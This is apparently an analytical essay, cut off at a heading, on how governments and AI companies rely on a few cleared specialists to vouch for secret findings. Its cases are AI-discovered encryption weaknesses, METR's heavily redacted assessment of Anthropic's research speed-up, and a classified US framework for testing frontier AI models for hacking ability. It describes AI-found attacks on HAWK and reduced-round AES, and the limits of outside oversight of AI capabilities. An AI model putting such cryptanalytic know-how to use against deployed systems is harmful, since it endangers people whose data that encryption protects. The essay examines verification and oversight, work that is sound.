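# Government reliance on cleared specialists to vouch for findings others cannot inspect

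## Why do governments rely on findings that only a few people may check?

Governments sometimes act on *withheld findings*, which are technical conclusions whose evidence is kept secret. A government, or a company holding secret material, authorises a few experts, called *cleared specialists*, to examine the evidence. They *vouch* for a finding by telling people who cannot see the evidence that it is correct. Everyone else relies on their word, including most of the officials who must act on the finding. This arrangement is familiar from nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and in 2026 it also came to cover important facts about artificial intelligence (AI).

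On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged the owners of systems such as US military communications networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signature methods designed to resist future quantum computers). According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, owners are to list every place where they depend on vulnerable algorithms, write the new standards into their purchases and plan to replace hardware where necessary. CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that the NSA also wanted them to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix at once. The NSA acted partly because AI companies had found weaknesses in present-day encryption and reported them in private.

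The official has not seen these weaknesses. The mathematics is probably too hard for someone who manages networks, and in that respect the official is no worse off than a patient taking a cardiologist's advice. But the official is also not allowed to read it, and neither are most of the mathematicians who could follow it.

### Why the evidence stays secret

Some findings are dangerous to publish. Anyone who reads a description of a flaw in widely used encryption can try to exploit it, so OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings and would not publish their methods. Nuclear physicists stopped publishing on fission for much the same reason before the United States entered the Second World War. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian of science Peter Galison (2004) credits their silence with the immediate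 effect that German scientists spent the war trying to slow neutrons with heavy water instead of graphite, which was far more useful.

Keeping a flaw in the mathematics of encryption secret can at best delay others from finding it. Galison describes how US classifiers distinguish subjective secrets, such as the hour of a parachute drop, from objective ones, such as the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus emits when it splits. An encryption flaw is an objective secret, which anyone with enough effort and equipment can work out.

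In other cases, a government could safely reveal a finding but not how it was obtained. Galison notes that astronomers discovered gamma-ray bursts through secret satellites that the United States built to catch Soviet violations of the nuclear test-ban treaty. The bursts themselves were harmless, but a full account of the readings would have shown Soviet planners what the satellites could detect. Similarly, a sufficiently detailed report can reveal the identity of a human informant.

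Company secrets are another reason to limit who may check a finding. From August to October 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic to estimate how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Galison shows how close this is to government practice. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, looked for a principled basis for nuclear secrecy and settled on trade-secret law, which had the same need-to-know rule and protected secrets such as the recipe for Coca-Cola, which Quist thought was better kept than most.

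These reasons can occur together. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outside readers cannot tell how much of the missing text each reason accounts for. For government secrets, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Barack Obama, bars officials from classifying information to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, but someone has to read the material to find out whether they have obeyed.

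### Who may look

The same order sets three conditions for seeing classified information. An agency head or a delegate must judge the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. The person must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also need the specific information for an authorised government task, a condition called need-to-know.

Clearance alone excludes fewer people than one might expect. *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports the official count for 2015 as 4,249,053 people, about 1.36 million of whom held Top Secret clearances. The need-to-know rule keeps most of them from seeing any given secret. Whoever holds the information decides whether a colleague needs it, according to a briefing booklet for cleared employees hosted by The Black Vault. So a specialist who has the highest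 clearance and a good reason to doubt a finding may have to ask for access from the office that produced it.

Compartments restrict access further by limiting a body of information to a closed list of people. The 2009 order provides for one version, the special access programme. Senior officials may create one when they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules will not protect it, and they must keep its membership "reasonably small". The Information Security Oversight Office supervises classification across the government, but for the most sensitive programmes an agency head may limit the office's access to its director.

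If a finding about a cipher is public, any mathematician with the right training can try to refute it. If it is classified, these rules exclude most of them. Few hold an American clearance, and most of those who do are working on something else and have no need to know. If the finding is in a compartment, only people named on a list can see it. The order encourages people with access to challenge a classification they think improper, and it requires agencies to protect them from retribution, but that procedure covers whether the information should be secret, not whether it is true.

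### Ordinary experts and closed groups

Relying on people who know better can be reasonable. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person B can rationally believe something for which only A has the evidence, as long as B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are about A, such as that A has done the necessary inquiry, and they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. If B relies on C's opinion of A, the chain must still end with somebody who has the evidence. Hardwig thought that people who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

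Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, who went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Scientists also don't generally repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems suspicious.

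Hardwig comes closest to explaining what protects outsiders when hardly anyone checks a finding in a remark about bias. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such faults matter less among peers, who can test the arguments instead of just accepting them, so biased colleagues "will be found out." Outsiders are protected because people with the skill to challenge the finding, most of whom owe the author nothing, could do so at any time.

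A closed group has only as much of that protection as the rivalry among its own members provides. By contrast, Anthropic published a result on 30 November 2026 about the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Within days, cryptographers at Cornell and IBM said under their own names that it was very far from a practical attack, as The Free Press Journal reported in *AI Fear*. An official who knew no mathematics could see that these verdicts agreed and that neither came from an Anthropic employee. The official had no comparable verdicts to read on the weaknesses that the companies reported in private.

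Galison concluded that the classified world was five to ten times larger than the open literature that reaches libraries. US officials took about 33 million classification actions in 2001, which at roughly ten pages each makes 330 million pages in a year, compared with some 60 million that the whole Harvard library system added. The estimate is rough, and by Galison's own account the experts disagree by several orders of magnitude. Pages are also a poor measure of findings, and all but about 260,000 of the actions were derivative, meaning that someone had reused material already classified. Still, the imbalance seems to have lasted. A Los Angeles Review of Books review of Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* puts the government's output at about three classified records for every unclassified one, at a cost of roughly $20 billion a year.

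Galison also names secret projects that went wrong. The Navy spent some $2.7 billion on its A-12 attack aircraft in a special access programme that proved unworkable, and the atomic airplane rested on scientific assumptions that Galison believes open review would have refuted. Open projects also fail expensively, so these examples don't show that secrecy was the cause. But they are what we would expect if Hardwig is right about how bad arguments come to light.

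### From the evidence to the public

Findings are usually retold several times before they reach the public. The specialist who studies the evidence writes an account that leaves out most of the method, because senior readers lack the time and training to follow it. The agency head works from a summary of that account, which often replaces a range with a single number or an adjective and so drops the uncertainty. The minister or president who makes the decision hears one agency position and may never learn that people within the agency disagreed. The public statement then tends to broaden the claim, so that a finding about particular systems under particular conditions sounds like a finding about all of them. These changes can happen without anyone lying, and each can occur earlier or later than the step where it is most common.

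METR's work at Anthropic offers a rare look at this process, though with a company in place of a government agency. Redactions removed much of the method, and Anthropic's public statement had left out some of the uncertainty months earlier. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR read both versions and judged that the public one understated the acceleration.

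METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Brinsa attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so presumably some did not share it, but the news coverage attributes it to METR as a whole. The Associated Press story in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, and mentions the restriction to well-specified tasks only several paragraphs later. This was a favourable case, because METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important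 evidence it could and could not discuss.

### Existence, absence and severity

How much these losses matter depends on what the specialist is vouching for. An *existence finding* is a conclusion that something exists or can be done, such as breaking a cipher, and one working example proves it. If specialists say they can read messages encrypted by a certain method, a sceptical official can encrypt a sentence and ask them to recover it. If they succeed, the official has proof without needing to understand how they did it. An attack that would cost too much to run is harder to verify, because the evidence is a written argument that someone competent has to read.

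An *absence finding* is a conclusion that someone looked for a thing, such as a dangerous ability in an AI model, and did not find it. No single piece of evidence can establish this, because the finding is only as good as the search. Whoever vouches for it must also vouch for what the testers tried, for how long, and how likely they were to notice the thing if it was there. Suppose that before testing there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, that the tests never raise a false alarm, and that the testers accurately report finding nothing. If the tests would reveal the ability half the time when it is there, this report lowers the chance to about 18% (0.15 divided by 0.85). If they would reveal it nine times in ten, the same report lowers the chance to about 4%.

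METR's assessment also contains an absence finding. The researchers wrote that they "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would stop further progress. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, listed this result under the words "No bottlenecks". Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work, and that METR said it had no confidence in the conclusion. Anyone who saw only the "No bottlenecks" label would therefore have been more confident in the finding than METR was.

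A reviewer with access can also judge whether a search for evidence was inadequate. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI-driven research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's criticism of the search did not show that the risk was high, but a reader who knew only Anthropic's conclusion could not have made it.

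A *judgement of severity* is about how bad something is, how soon it will matter and for whom. It usually depends on an existence finding (the weakness is real) and several absence findings (nobody has a faster version of the attack, no adversary has found it yet). It also requires forecasts about computers, budgets and enemies, on which a mathematician has no special authority. If no attack comes, it may never be clear whether the alarm was needless or the upgrades worked.

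The network official received two such judgements on the same day. The NSA spoke of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the NSA and two other US offices said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use. The statements are compatible, since a threat can be serious but slow. But it was unclear to outsiders how significant the companies' discoveries were, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The official still had to decide how much money to move and which equipment could wait.

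## What happened when AI found weaknesses in encryption and the details were withheld?

In July 2026, more than four months before the NSA's warning, Anthropic publicly released the full details of two attacks on encryption. Its researchers had found the attacks with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*.

The first attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer prove that a message or a piece of software comes from the stated sender. HAWK was a candidate in a competition for new post-quantum signatures run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, but the model found a symmetry in its mathematics that they had missed. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the number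 of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to about 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

The second attack was on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for scrambling data with a key that both sides share. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Anthropic's attack works on a version with seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which nobody could obtain.

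Both findings show that an attack exists, but the AES attack was much harder to check than the HAWK attack. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so a sceptic can test it on a fresh key. Nobody can run the AES attack, which the model found in a week. Two researchers who weren't experts in cryptography then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the claim and write the paper.

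Anthropic had sent the attack on HAWK to HAWK's designers in June, and had given the US government and industry partners advance copies of its results. In the July post, it also asked what researchers should do in a harder case, where a model finds a weakness that immediately affects systems in use. Anthropic thought that academia, government and industry should work out the answer together.

### The private reports and the request to pause

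The government and the companies took up that question without most or all of the academics. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, that they had been talking in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

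The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

Reports differ on what the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of an article on the German site heise, the NSA wanted them to confine the research to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Both could describe the same request, since most of a company's researchers would experience that restriction as a pause. But if the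 second account is right, the research was meant to continue, and only people working with the NSA could check it.

### Two weeks of rumours about lattices

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to publish other results, about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. It sent them to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for signing messages, depend on lattice problems that seem to be hard even for quantum computers. Both standards use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebra makes them efficient but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

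The US government received drafts too. Anthropic evidently planned to let a few experts review the work first, then publish everything with their verdict, much as it had done with HAWK, but this time word got out. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly holding back cryptographic "bombshells", according to a timeline in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Two days later, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), he wrote of a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson then posted a scrambled form of the main paper's title, which somebody unscrambled within a day.

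On 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, linked to the website of a new body called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The site listed one statement, marked "Forthcoming". Weis soon explained that the link was not an announcement and that the group was independent of Anthropic, but by then people online were discussing whether AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, one of the two main methods that protect web traffic. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told customers that no public information confirmed such a discovery.

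Cryptocurrencies were a particular worry, because anyone who can forge their signatures can spend other people's money. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had seen a draft, announced on 30 November that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as currently deployed. Kobeissi was vouching for this to people who could not yet read the paper. The next day, with the papers out, Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me", as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The headline quotes Mert Mumtaz, who runs an infrastructure company for the Solana blockchain. Elliot Glazer, another critic, said that a theoretical result of this kind had never needed special disclosure and that the weeks of secrecy had caused the panic.

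Glazer has a good case about the lattice papers. Their authors found no practical attack, so an enemy had little to misuse, and the delay let a rumour about one piece of mathematics grow into one about all encryption. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait. But Anthropic could not know on 16 November what the outside cryptographers would conclude. If one of them had found a way to make the attack more efficient, a two-week delay would have seemed short.

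### What outsiders could check in the lattice papers

Anthropic released four papers on the evening of 30 November. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published at the same time, explains why the algorithm is important in theory but useless in practice.

The size of these lattices depends on the degree *n* of each structured component and the number of components, called the rank *k*. For a fixed *k*, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which is far slower than the exponential growth that cryptographers hope for. As a simplified example, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies *n* to the power log₂ *n* by about 131,000, but it multiplies 2 to the power *n* by a 78-digit number. Increasing *n* would therefore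 make a structured lattice safer by much less than engineers had believed.

Larger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep *n* at 256 and add components, and the algorithm's exponent rises with the number of components, *k*. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions of both standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. CIRG expected others to improve the new attack soon but left open whether any improvement would threaten the standards.

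CIRG had 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. Otto noted that its website gave no rules for choosing incidents or publishing findings and did not say whether the group had formal authority. Anthropic decided which members saw the results early. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards and so has a reputation to protect. He also gave IBM's public verdict, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, and relied on the same figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so an official who treated CIRG and IBM as two separate opinions would be counting one estimate twice.

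That would be a serious problem if the papers were secret, but anyone who suspected CIRG of judging the standards too leniently could redo the calculation. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, published its own researchers' analysis on 1 December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also judged the necessary resources to be "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer".

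A computer could also check part of the work. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic published its main claims in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that software can verify line by line. Someone who trusts Lean doesn't need to trust Anthropic or its model about whether those proofs are valid. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statements mean what the papers claim, and Knodel warned that a verified proof doesn't establish what a result means for security. CIRG separately estimated, with help from AI models, how much computation the attack would take at real key sizes. Nobody can test that estimate by running the attack, since the necessary quantum computers don't exist.

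Anthropic also made some claims that no outsider could check. It said it had tried and failed to turn the algorithm into a practical threat to widely deployed systems. It reported finding no better attacks with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on *unstructured* lattices, which lack the extra algebra. CIRG treated the result for unstructured lattices, together with new theorems in the papers, as meaningful evidence that those systems are safe. The theorems are public, but outsiders cannot tell how thorough the failed searches were. CIRG seems to have recognised this, because it asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each.

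### The warning of 2 December

The government's warning came two days after the papers, when many people had just decided that the scare was unfounded. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to the Journal's report in Hindustan Times.

The NSA had a reason to call even a slow threat "significant". It said that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". If a military message must stay secret for ten years and a practical attack is five years away, sending it with the old encryption is already a mistake, even though nobody can read it today. The owners of military networks send far more messages like this than most people do.

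The three agencies' joint denial of an "immediate and widespread threat" grew stronger as others repeated it. Read strictly, it left room for an immediate threat to a few targets, or a widespread one later. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that the discovery posed no immediate threat, and on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Perhaps they all meant the same thing, but someone who read only the later statements would not know that the agencies' denial was narrower.

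The agencies did not name the affected systems, and The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that they also gave banks no timetable or technical requirements. The agencies were speeding up an existing programme. President Trump had signed an order on post-quantum encryption in June, and the White House budget office had told federal agencies in a memo to protect key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031.

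Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in endorsing the guidance that evening. Their endorsements are weak evidence that the findings are correct. A company can support a move to post-quantum encryption because of the threat from quantum computers alone, and most of these companies had been planning one for years.

NIST followed with a statement on 3 December. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised to retire the older, quantum-vulnerable ones on a faster schedule, but gave no new dates. The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian found this less reassuring than it sounded. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he noted that NIST tied its confidence to the research Anthropic had reported, which appeared to mean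 the published lattice papers. NIST did not seem to address the private findings.

Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the missing information in a joint statement. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, that the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and that they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies also said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

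The companies' statement did not mention the request to pause. AFP took one sentence, which said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, as a sign that the work was continuing. The statement attributes that view to Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. The companies clearly agreed with her, and they used the present tense to describe testing their models' cryptographic abilities. They also said they were strengthening safeguards on both internal and commercial models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. All of this is compatible with a partial pause.

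### Who checked the private findings?

The US agencies reached their view together with the companies that made the discoveries. NSA mathematicians are among the few people well qualified to judge such work, and presumably some of them read it. But neither the agencies nor the companies have said who read it, how long the review took or whether anyone disagreed.

The joint statement says only that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic "separately found weaknesses", not whether they found the same one. If two teams with different models found the same flaw without contact, each would have confirmed the other's work. But the wording could equally mean two unrelated flaws, each found by one company and never examined by the other.

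Britain's confirmation of the finding may not have been independent. Whitehouse told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", which the HeadTopics summary called independent confirmation. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA had briefed the NCSC. In the NCSC's press release of 3 December, its chief executive, Richard Horne, referred to the American advisory and did not mention any British check of the mathematics. GCHQ certainly employs people who could have done one. If they worked through the argument themselves, Whitehouse's statement adds considerable support to the finding. If they only heard the NSA's account, any error in it would be a *shared error*, a mistake that several reviewers make because they rely on the same source.

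Outsiders can at least watch what the briefed parties do. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed and the matter was serious. He moved its deadline for finishing the switch to post-quantum encryption from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information", with most critical systems due by the end of March, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Early migration is expensive, and companies don't usually spend that much to support a story they don't believe. The labs' own deadline is evidence for the same reason, although they also have an interest in appearing responsible and in showing how capable their models are.

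The NCSC was also briefed and kept its existing deadlines, asking British organisations to complete their highest-priority work by the start of 2031. Whitehouse said that the discovery made it more important to meet them. Horne advised most users to take "a measured approach". The people with inside information agreed that the weakness was real but acted on quite different timescales. Their positions explain some of the difference, since Cloudflare can update its own servers while the NCSC advises hospitals and power companies. They may also disagree about how severe the weakness is, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference that explains.

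Others tried to work out which algorithm the discovery affected. Prince advised people to assume that it affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method on the web. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had flagged and inferred that the discovery might be an attack that runs on ordinary computers and targets 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a common curve of this size, was "broken", and added that cryptographers use the word more loosely than other people. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256.

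These clues point in roughly the same direction, but they are weaker than they look. As Sen observed in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, the NSA did not call any algorithm broken in its guidance. The NSA did not approve any of the flagged algorithms for national security systems in the first place, so it might have published much the same list whatever the companies had found. It also accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change, which fits poorly with Prince's advice unless the weakness matters only for shorter keys or Prince was being cautious.

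No one has shown outsiders a demonstration either. VandeHei's account suggests this is because the companies had not broken encryption and would need far more computing power to do it. If so, the private findings resemble the AES attack more than the HAWK attack. They may be valid, but the proof is a long argument, and for now only people the companies and the government have chosen can read it.

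### The dispute over withholding the details

The companies argue mainly that early discovery gives defenders time. Hospitals and banks need years to replace their equipment, and they can start without knowing the method. The remedy is to install the post-quantum standards, whichever older algorithm has the flaw. VandeHei thought the government and the companies had handled the matter with "smart, proactive thinking".

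The delay may be short, though, since the companies also said that American laboratories are not the only ones. It is useful if owners upgrade in that time. Cloudflare and the two labs probably will, but a water company with equipment it hasn't updated in a decade may not, and a warning that names no algorithm and gives no reason is unlikely to make upgrading a top budget priority.

Soghoian's objections concern the risks of acting without details. A rushed migration is more expensive than a planned one and can take down important systems, and Soghoian cited the recent failure at the US aviation regulator as a warning about careless network changes. Owners who don't know which algorithm is weak also can't easily decide what to replace first. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, urged calm and said people were reading too much into the advisories, which he said described a strategic priority,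 not an emergency. He may well be right, but readers had to rely on his word.

Secrecy also made it hard to dispel false claims. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli, apparently as a joke, spread a rumor of a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it outright. A week earlier most people would have found the rumor absurd, but now they knew that the companies were withholding something about encryption.

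The people best placed to correct such claims kept quiet. As Soghoian understood it, the outside experts who knew about the private findings had sworn secrecy and would risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. This weakens the protection Hardwig described, in which peers who owe an author nothing can expose a bad argument. An expert who privately thought the NSA had exaggerated would have strong reasons not to say so, and the public would be unable to tell whether the experts' silence meant they agreed.

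Much of the disagreement is about whether the government could have named the affected algorithm without revealing the attack. Naming it would have helped owners decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown hostile researchers where to look, and an attack is much easier to find once people know it exists. This was a strong reason for silence in the summer, when few people suspected anything. It was weaker by 4 December, because Schneier and Valsorda had both publicly pointed to 256-bit curves, and any foreign intelligence service could read what they wrote. Withholding the name protected little if they were right, and if they were wrong, people were hurrying to replace the wrong algorithm and only someone with access to the details could correct them.

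Soghoian also asked who should make such decisions. Many cryptographers already distrust the NSA because of its past influence on encryption standards. If its code-breakers found these weaknesses years ago and kept them secret for spying, the country lost the chance to start moving earlier and avoid the rush. Soghoian had no evidence that they did. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thought it favoured secrecy and probably did not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Soghoian wanted people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, had asked for a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies hours before the lattice papers appeared. Both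 are from outside the intelligence agencies, but they would still need someone to tell them whether the mathematics was right.

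## Who tests advanced AI models for the US government, and who sees the results?

The NSA has the main say over which AI models count as exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump gave its director that role on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Until then, CAISI, a civilian office that published some of its results, had done most of the government's testing of unreleased models.

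### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Under Section 3 of the order, the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, had 60 days to design a testing system. They had to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*.

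The NSA director determines which models are covered, after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy for the White House. The order is less clear about who sets the threshold. It assigns that work to all three bodies, but its next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold, the verdict on each model or both. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean that the three bodies set the threshold and the director applies it. If they are right, the Treasury and CISA can object to a badly placed threshold. For decisions on individual models, the director must consult CISA but doesn't need its agreement, and the order doesn't mention the Treasury.

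The remaining steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find their own weaknesses first. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public may get the model much later than these partners, or never. The order also rules out using this section to require a licence or permit for new models.

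A model's score under this system determines whether the developer is asked for early access, not whether the model passes or fails. The order doesn't describe what should happen if the testers find something alarming. Rosen and O'Brien wanted the detailed framework to state how companies must act on the findings before releasing a model further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were narrow or the review was too short.

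### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. According to The Next Web, the benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House would not release it. An official said that material being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the testing rules and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. So the companies whose models are most likely to be covered helped write the rules, which their customers and smaller competitors can't read. The public has little more than a White House official's outline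 of the tests, reported in The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* (2026). The official mentioned finding vulnerabilities and penetrating outside networks.

On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration to ask for a public framework. They wanted to know how the administration would decide whether a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The deadline passed on 2 September, and the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

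The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and got 132 pages. The AI researcher and commentator Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described them as almost entirely redacted. Marcus could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been involved in the discussions.

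It is also unclear how much testing has happened under the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". He didn't say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*) or whether any developer had yet given the NSA an unreleased model (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*).

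The framework does not cover "all the models." The White House told developers in August that the framework would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. One practical reason is that the government can't control who uses such a model after its release. But the exclusion limits how long the framework can keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap persists, an ability that leads the NSA to restrict a closed model in January will probably be available in an open one by August.

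### CAISI and the halt to publication

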